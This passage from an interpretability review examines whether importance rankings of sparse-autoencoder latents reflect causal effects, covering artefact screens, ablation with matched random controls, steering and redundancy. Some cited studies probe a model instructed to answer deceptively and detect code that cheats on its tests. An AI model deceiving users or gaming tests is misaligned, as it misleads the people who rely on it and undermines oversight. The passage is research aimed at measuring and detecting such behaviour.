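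- The *answer-order* score is the share of variation that remains within a given question and template, where only the order of the answers changes.
- The *text* score is the latent's strongest association with the question's category, text lengths, similarities between the answers, or common patterns of words.

They converted each score into a percentile among the latents tested in the same setting and took the highest of the four as the latent's artefact risk. A risk of 0.90 means that the latent ranked above 90% of the others on at least one score, not that it has a 90% probability of being an artefact. They excluded latents with a risk above 0.80 in any contributing setting. Of 81,304 latents with some predictive value, 2,205 met this requirement and several others, such as evidence from at least two datasets.

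Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the same screen to an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations with SAE latents. Its classifiers used 711 latents, of which 679 (95.5%) were above the cut-off in every setting where the method had selected them. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers on randomly chosen active latents, so the choice of latents contributed little to the prediction.

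The 95.5% needs context because the scores are percentiles, so a fixed share of latents fails even if none depends much on format. If the four scores were unrelated, 59% of all latents (1 − 0.8⁴) would exceed 0.80 on at least one. HalluSAE's latents failed more often, in 98.9% of all combinations of latent and setting.

How often a latent fires also affects its risk. In the later intervention tests, the median HalluSAE latent was active in 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the latents that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected. A latent that fires in 0.13% of prompts, and only with one of the three templates, would still have a template score of only about 0.004, because most questions with that template don't activate it. A frequent latent with a much weaker preference for one template could easily score higher. The screen therefore favours rare latents, whether or not they are free of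 artefacts.

### What the selected latents did to the answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the 300 best predictors that passed the screen. They narrowed these to 55 by checking whether each latent's direction in the SAE's dictionary points towards the correct letter or the best wrong one. They then changed one latent at a time on new questions, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen active latents.

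| Tokens edited | Latents | Edits | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
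| Last token | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

On the question and option tokens together, the selected latents moved the margin by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146 (95% interval for the difference 0.014 to 0.067). The selected latents also corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. But these are 35 corrections in more than 41,000 edits, from at most 14 combinations of latent and prompt, and the same edits turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones. At the last token, the selected latents moved the margin less than random ones.

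The direction of the effects was also unstable. Changes towards and away from the correct answer almost cancelled out, averaging +0.002 for the question and −0.005 for the options. When the researchers changed only the template or the order of the answers, the selected latents were not detectably more likely than random ones to move the margin in the same direction again. Raising a latent further strengthened its effect at each step in only 51.8% of cases.

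Part of the selected latents' advantage may arise because the random latents had different activity and received edits of different sizes. After statistical adjustment for these differences, the advantage on question and option tokens fell to 0.021, with an interval that includes zero. It remained clear only on the option tokens, at 0.049. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the selected latents influence which answers the model prefers in a given context but are not the mechanism behind its errors.

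### When adjustment removes a real cause

A screen that rejects every latent related to the option letter may also reject the latents that the model uses to give its answer, because a model that has to name a letter needs some internal variable that depends on letters. Nearly all the HalluSAE latents failed the artefact test, yet at the last token they moved the margin about eleven times as far as the selected latents did. They fire far more often, which may account for some of the difference, and they didn't correct answers more reliably.

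The same can happen in the running example. By construction, the model doesn't refuse because of length, so matching on length rightly removes C. But a second model with an identical table of latents and labels could refuse many long prompts and use C to detect them. Matching on length would again reduce C's score to zero, although C is now a cause of refusal. A score that disappears after matching shows that the latent predicts nothing beyond the matched property. This can be true whether the latent is a by-product of that property or the variable through which the property affects the model.

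Adjustment is even riskier for properties of the text that the model writes, because a latent can affect the answer by changing them. Suppose that a latent makes the model reason at greater length, so that 90% of answers have long reasoning when it is active and 10% do when it is inactive. Long reasoning leads to a correct answer in 80% of cases and short reasoning in 40%. The model is right 76% of the time with the latent active and 44% with it inactive. The latent therefore raises accuracy by 32 points, but matching on length would reduce its score to zero, because it makes no difference among answers with equally long reasoning.

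Ma and colleagues face a version of this problem when they treat a latent for the word "wait" as a surface cue, though they acknowledge that wording and reasoning often go together. If writing "wait" makes a model more likely to check its previous step, a latent that makes the model write "wait" contributes to the reasoning.

Researchers can avoid the clearest mistakes by matching only on properties that are fixed before the model runs, such as the prompt's length, topic and template, and by reporting each latent's score before and after matching. A latent like C, whose score disappears after matching, can remain a candidate with a note that it varies with prompt length. Ablating C would reduce the number of refusals in the second model but not change it in the first.

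## Interventions on the highest-ranked latents

Ablation can also distinguish latent A from its copy B, which no analysis of the recorded table can do. Later layers use A but not B, so only removing A changes the model's output.

With a real ranking, the result of an intervention is harder to interpret, because almost any large change to a network's activations alters its output somehow. A convincing test has to show that changing the top-ranked latents affects the behaviour more than changing comparable latents does, and that the model otherwise still works.

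### Designing the test

The researcher uses half of the transcripts to rank the latents and the other half for the intervention, and keeps all rewordings of a request in the same half.

For each prompt in the second half, the researcher runs the model again and subtracts the chosen latents' contributions from the activation vector h:

h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

The sum covers the chosen latents, with activations zⱼ and dictionary directions dⱼ. The later layers then continue from h′.

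This formula edits the original vector, so it keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which can matter more than its size suggests. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in layer 31 of the robot-control model OpenVLA with SAE reconstructions, without removing any latents. The reconstructions captured 99.5% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. In layer 16, the reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance, and the success rate fell to zero.

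The comparison group is a *matched random control*, an equal number of random latents that fire as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Frequency matters because ablating a latent can only affect transcripts in which it is active. Latent A is active in half of the transcripts, so ablating it could change up to half of the outcomes. A random latent that fires in 1% of transcripts could change at most 1%, however important it is. Strength matters because ablating a larger activation changes h more. One way to match both is to bin the latents by firing frequency and average activation, then replace each chosen latent with a random one from its bin.

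Many random sets of latents are better than one, because random latents can have real effects. In the multiple-choice study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, random latents moved the model's answers nearly as far as the selected latents did. Jin and colleagues found that amplifying one randomly sampled latent made a robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the robot still completed the task in all 30 trials. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, so a stricter test needs more sets.

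The refusal rate also falls when the model produces gibberish, so the researcher should test unrelated outputs too, such as answers to harmless factual questions, and check that the text is still coherent. Automatic checks for loops and unusual length can miss the damage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes interventions after which the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level, but such checks found no degenerate text.

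In the running example, the second half of the data contains 500 prompts with 250 refusals. The results might look like this:

| Ablated latent | Refusals | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 90% |
| A | 100 | 90% |
| B | 250 | 90% |
| C | 250 | 90% |
| Random latent matched to A (average of 20) | 245 | 89% |

Latent A is active in 200 of the 250 refusals, and ablating it prevents 150 of them. Ablating a matched latent, which fires about as often, prevents five on average, so firing frequency alone does not explain A's effect.

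### A truth probe and the latents behind the answers

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied much of this design to a ranking from a linear probe. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, instructed it to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They measured the behaviour by the margin at the last token of the prompt:

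M = logit(True) − logit(False)

An ablation flips an answer if it changes the sign of M. The probe is a direction w in the activations of layer 20 that separates true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. An SAE with 16,384 latents decomposes the same activations.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents in two ways:

- *Probe alignment* is |w · dⱼ|, the extent to which the latent's direction points along the probe's.
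- *Output gradient* is the average of |∂M/∂zⱼ|, the rate at which the margin responds to a small change in the latent.

The two rankings had little in common. Their top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for every list length from 16 to 200. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.10.

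Ablating latents that were high on both rankings had the largest effect. Ablating 16 of them flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating the same number of latents that were high only on the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model always answered "True" or "False".

The gap between the shared and probe-only latents was smaller in a separate test on held-out statements. Tiwari and colleagues derived the probe and both rankings from half of the statements, then ablated 28 latents from each group on the other half. Ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only latents and 1.0% for the random ones. The order was the same as before, but the shared latents flipped only about 1.4 times as many answers as the probe-only ones.

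Ablating more latents did not always flip more answers. Ablating 96 of the 126 shared latents flipped 31% of the answers, but ablating all of them flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked latents pushed the margin in the opposite direction.

In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues compared sets of 16 latents chosen in five ways and also measured how much each ablation changed the probe's own output.

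| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The method in the first row gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the weighted latents reproduce the probe's output, with a penalty that keeps most weights small. Only three of its 16 latents were among the 16 best aligned with the probe. The two sets differ because alignment doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. The probe's output is approximately the sum of zⱼ(w · dⱼ), so a latent with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 10 contributes 1.

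Ablating the 16 shared latents flipped twice as many answers as ablating the 16 best-aligned latents, even though the shared latents made up only 5.7% of the activation vector's length and the best-aligned ones made up 13.9%. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the results. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as ablating the best set of 16 latents.

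These results show that a probe's weights alone identify the latents behind the answers poorly, and that adding activations helps a lot. They are weaker evidence about importance rankings in general, because the study covers one layer of one model with one linear probe, which was trained on whole activation vectors rather than a table of latents. Tree-based scores depend on how the latents vary across examples, so they may be closer to the activation-aware method than to alignment alone.

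The comparison between shared and probe-only latents is also uneven, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared ones partly by the gradient of M, the quantity they later used to count flips. This can't fully explain the difference, since the latents with the highest gradients flipped only 5.4% of the answers. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap picks out latents that are both active and aligned. But neither ranking uses activation, and the correlation between gradient and mean activation was only 0.07, so it is unclear why combining the rankings works.

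The random latents matched the highest-ranked ones only in number. If 100 of the 16,384 latents are active at a token, a random set of 16 will contain no active latent on about 91% of prompts. Ablating a random set will therefore usually change nothing, which makes the 1% very easy to exceed.

In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared latents changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and four of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). Tiwari and colleagues take the 86-to-4 split as a sign of directional control, but it is partly due to the model having answered "True" far more often. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation didn't make the model more honest.

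A ranking may be too unstable to test. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic regressions with different penalties, all with a training accuracy of at least 98%, and compared each probe's top 30 latents with those of an unpenalised probe. The lists shared about 23 latents with a weak penalty but only about four with the strongest, so they left logistic regression out of the main experiment.

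### Matched controls in a positive case

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found much larger effects with a stricter control. They gave Gemma 2 2B four tasks that require following a pattern in the prompt. In the copying task, for example, a sequence of random words appears twice, and during the second appearance the model has to output the word that came next the first time. In the labelling task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among distractors and output their label.

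They used only examples that the model had answered correctly. From SAEs with about 65,000 latents, they selected those that fired at the last token in at least 90% of a task's examples, and did so consistently across different versions of the task. They then ablated all the selected latents together at that token. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets, each with the same number of latents and similar firing frequency and average activation. The results for one type of SAE were as follows.

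| Task | Selected latents | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing made-up rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Ablating the nine latents lowered accuracy on the labelling task by more than 80 points, from 100%. Ablating the matched sets lowered it by about six points, so activity and strength are not the main reasons for the larger drop. Hoang and colleagues repeated the test with two other types of SAE, and ablating the selected latents did more damage than ablating the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The size of the effect varied a lot. With one of the other SAEs, accuracy on the labelling task was still 76.5% after 25 selected latents were ablated.

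This is good evidence that the selected sets matter for these tasks, but it doesn't validate an importance score. Hoang and colleagues chose latents by how regularly they fired on correct answers, without comparing how regularly they fired on wrong ones. Such latents may support something more general than the task. Four of the five copying latents were also among the nine for labelling, which suggests this. The result also applies to each set as a whole, and Hoang and colleagues note that it doesn't show that each latent is necessary.

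### Competing rankings in robot-control models

Jin and colleagues used ablation to compare several rankings on the same models. They recorded simulated robots performing household tasks and identified key moments from the arm's movements, such as when it reached or released an object. The *event-aligned* ranking places latents higher if their activation jumps or changes level at these moments. The *window-mean* ranking orders latents by their average activation around these moments, and the *task-mean* ranking by their average activation over the whole task. The comparison group consisted of random latents that fired at least once.

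Each intervention set a single latent to zero, and the success rates were averaged over the top few latents of each ranking. The experiments covered OpenVLA and also π0.5, which has a vision-language backbone and a separate "action expert" that generates the movements. The table includes one layer from each of these two parts.

| Part of the model | No edit | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
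|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, the top latents in the event-aligned ranking were clearly more influential than those in the other rankings. The event-aligned ranking shared only 5% of its top latents with each of the two rankings by average activation, which shared 95% with each other. However, the effect was not specific to particular events or tasks. When Jin and colleagues tested event-selected latents on other tasks, success fell by nearly the same amount, so these latents probably contribute to movements that many tasks share.

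Every single ablation in the backbone had little effect. In the action expert, zeroing the top latents from any of the three rankings reduced success to almost zero. This included the task-mean ranking, which uses no information about what the robot is doing at any moment. Zeroing the most active latents changes the activations most, and this may be enough to disable the robot. The comparison with random latents can't rule this out because they were not matched for activity. Jin and colleagues likewise interpret the collapse as broad sensitivity rather than evidence for the event-aligned ranking.

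### Redundant latents

Ablation can also miss a real cause. Suppose a different model refuses if either A or B is active. Because B is a copy of A, ablating one leaves the other to trigger every refusal, so neither seems to matter. Only ablating both reveals their role. Redundancy therefore affects ablation, just as it dilutes importance scores.

*Steering grids* describes a similar case in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Three latents with nearly perpendicular directions all seemed to relate to philosophical language. Pushing the model away from any one of them left its recipes and repair instructions intact, but pushing it away from all three together filled some of the same texts with placeholder words. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts after the joint intervention, compared with 6 of 2,400 after equally large changes in random directions.

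Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports a less clear example of redundancy. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". An SAE trained on such sentences contained latents that each fired when one particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of them lowered the logit of the correct name, relative to the other name, by 0.67 on average, and had almost no effect on sentences about other people. When Munigety ablated 15 such latents together, the model still chose correctly on 98.4% of prompts.

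Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. Ablating 15 latents together is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because each latent relates to a single name. In a sentence about Mary, removing the latents for Tom and Jane should do little, so the joint ablation removes only one or a few relevant latents per prompt. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here. The joint ablation reduced the correct name's average lead from 3.71 logits to 3.33, a real effect but rarely enough to change the answer. A better test of redundancy would remove every latent for Mary on sentences about Mary and measure the lead.

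The same experiments show that a latent's selectivity need not reflect its influence. For each of ten latents, Munigety divided the latent's average activation when its name was the right answer by its average activation when the name was the wrong one. The correlation between this ratio and the effect of ablation was −0.56, and the two most selective latents, for Sid and Eve, had the two smallest effects. With ten latents, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The negative relation is therefore uncertain, but the results don't suggest that the most selective latents have the largest effects.

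A latent's effect on the output can also depend on how a sentence is worded. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the latents still fired reliably for their names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A latent can therefore remain useful for monitoring even when rewording removes much of its effect on the output.

### Removing a latent or removing the information

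Ablating a latent usually leaves its information available elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example in which the activation vector contains the same binary value twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first entry. Setting that entry to zero gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y exactly from the second entry.

If the later layers read the first entry, the model fails at the task although the information is still present. If they read the second, the model is unaffected even though it needs the information. Jiang concludes that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs what the probe found, and recommends training a new probe after every ablation to check whether the information is gone.

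Jiang ran this check on small networks that had learned to track a changing quantity, such as whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even (parity), or how deeply brackets were nested. New probes recovered the original accuracy after the ablation, with one model going from 98.7% before to 98.8% after. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still decode the nesting depth perfectly.

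To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used an existing method called *iterative nullspace projection*. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance or it has removed a set number of directions. Jiang then removed all these directions from the running model and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

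Removing the whole set of directions reversed several conclusions. On parity and a second task, rearranging three objects, removing one direction had reduced the models' advantage over chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The models had seemed not to use the information only because removing one direction left most of it in place.

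On the bracket task, the thorough version removed 100 of the 128 available dimensions, and removing even 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the transformer's advantage. The comparison was much clearer with 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions eliminated 83% of the advantage and removing random ones eliminated 4%. The removal was also often incomplete. For one type of network, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed. Information that only a nonlinear probe can read may also remain.

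Single ablations are still useful, although Jiang's argument limits what they can show. If ablating A reduces refusals much more than ablating matched latents does, later layers must depend on A's contribution, whether or not B carries the same information. This is enough to show which latent the model uses, but not that the model would be unable to refuse without this information, because another latent might take over after a little retraining. An ablation that has no effect is much less informative unless a new probe also fails.

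With an SAE, the new probe should use the full activation vector, because the dictionary may omit some of the information. Tiwari and colleagues found this when they applied their method to a Qwen3-8B probe for code that cheats on its tests. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for only 26% of the probe's output, and the reconstruction error accounted for the other 74%. Ablating the latents changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones. A researcher who looked only at the latents would have thought the information was largely gone.

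### Unnatural states

Setting a latent to zero is a mild change if the latent is usually inactive, but zero is an extreme value for a latent that fires on nearly every prompt, like those Hoang and colleagues selected. The later layers then receive an activation vector unlike any from normal use, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the latent's usual role. Zeroing random latents with the same firing frequency partly controls for this, because it is equally unusual.

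Values that are each common on their own can form a combination that never occurs normally. In the running example, A is often inactive, but never while B is active. Ablating A while B is active creates this mismatch, as shuffling A's column does in permutation importance. If a later component responds to B without A, that response would affect the output only during the experiment. Replacing A with its average or with its value from another prompt avoids extreme values but can still create mismatches.

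Steering usually takes the model further from its normal states. Suppose that the later layers read along A's direction, and that B's direction is nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.1. In normal use, B has an activation of 1 and shifts the later layers' input by only 0.1 along A's direction. If a researcher raises B to 10, the shift is as large as the one from A at its normal value of 1, and the model starts to refuse. Steering B can therefore produce refusals even though B contributes very little to them in normal use.

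The apparent role of a latent can also change with the strength of steering. *Steering grids* examines a latent that seemed, from the texts that activated it most, to represent disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, Qwen3-1.7B included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. With moderate amplification, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimers, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. With stronger amplification, the disclaimers disappeared completely. A researcher who tried only one strength might have assigned the latent a different role.

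### Ablation or steering

Researchers disagree about whether ablation or steering is the better test. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue for steering in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. They argue that ablation often misses real causes because several latents share a concept and the model can recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of many, so other latents can't compensate in the same way.

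The meaning of a failed ablation depends on how the researchers linked the latent to the behaviour. If they did so by steering, the failure could equally mean that steering exaggerated the latent's role. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range. They steered in both directions at twice each latent's highest recorded activation to make the effects easy to recognise.

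They generated 72 texts for each latent and had a language model look for a consistent effect. A latent passed if the effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts for each of two or more combinations of prompt type and steering direction. As a control, they also steered with random directions of similar strength, and 72% of these passed in the earliest of the three layers, 60% in the middle one and 40% in the latest. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a latent has a role of its own.

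The type of effect was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had effects too inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected latents. Some of the selected latents made the model return to its assistant persona, but none of the random directions did. Danilov and colleagues can therefore still argue that strong steering alone would be unlikely to produce particular effects.

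Steering can also miss latents that have a causal role. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. For latents involved in copying and similar tasks, the changes usually had no common direction, probably because the correct word is different each time. Such a latent can be essential for copying even though amplifying it doesn't favour any particular word. A steering test for one recognisable effect would probably miss it, but an ablation test that measures accuracy would detect it.

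Ablation is a better test than steering of whether the model uses a latent, because it removes a contribution that was present when the behaviour occurred. If ablating the latent has a much larger effect than ablating matched random latents, the result directly supports the claim that the model uses it. If steering has an effect but ablation does not, the latent may be one of several redundant causes, or steering may have produced the behaviour in a way that does not normally occur. Ablating the latent together with its likely copies can help distinguish these explanations. Steering only within the latent's normal range can also help, for instance by raising latent A from zero to its typical active value on prompts that the model would otherwise answer.

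### The missing test for tree-based rankings

None of the intervention studies in this section tests latents ranked by a tree ensemble. Tiwari and colleagues used a linear probe, Hoang and colleagues used firing frequency, and Jin and colleagues used patterns of activation over time. Xiong and colleagues came closest. They steered some of the latents in their boosted-tree hallucination detector, and steering at least one had the opposite effect from what the detector suggested.

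It is therefore unknown whether a high impurity, permutation or Shapley score from a tree ensemble predicts a large effect on the model. Tree-based scores take activations into account, which helped in the truth-probe experiment. But they divide credit among duplicate latents, so some latents the model uses may rank too low to be tested.

With these rankings, it is particularly important that the random control latents are as active as the top-ranked ones. Impurity importance probably favours latents that fire often, and ablating such latents tends to change more outputs. The top-ranked latents could therefore affect refusals more than less active random latents do, even if the ranking contained no information about which latents cause refusals. The task-mean ranking in π0.5 shows how large this effect could be, since intervening on latents selected by average activation alone was enough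 to stop the robot.

A direct test would use one half of the transcripts to rank the latents separately by impurity importance, permutation importance and difference of class means. It would then ablate the top 20 from each ranking on the other half, and compare the effect with that of ablating random sets matched to that list. These comparisons would show whether a forest finds more influential latents than the simple difference of means.
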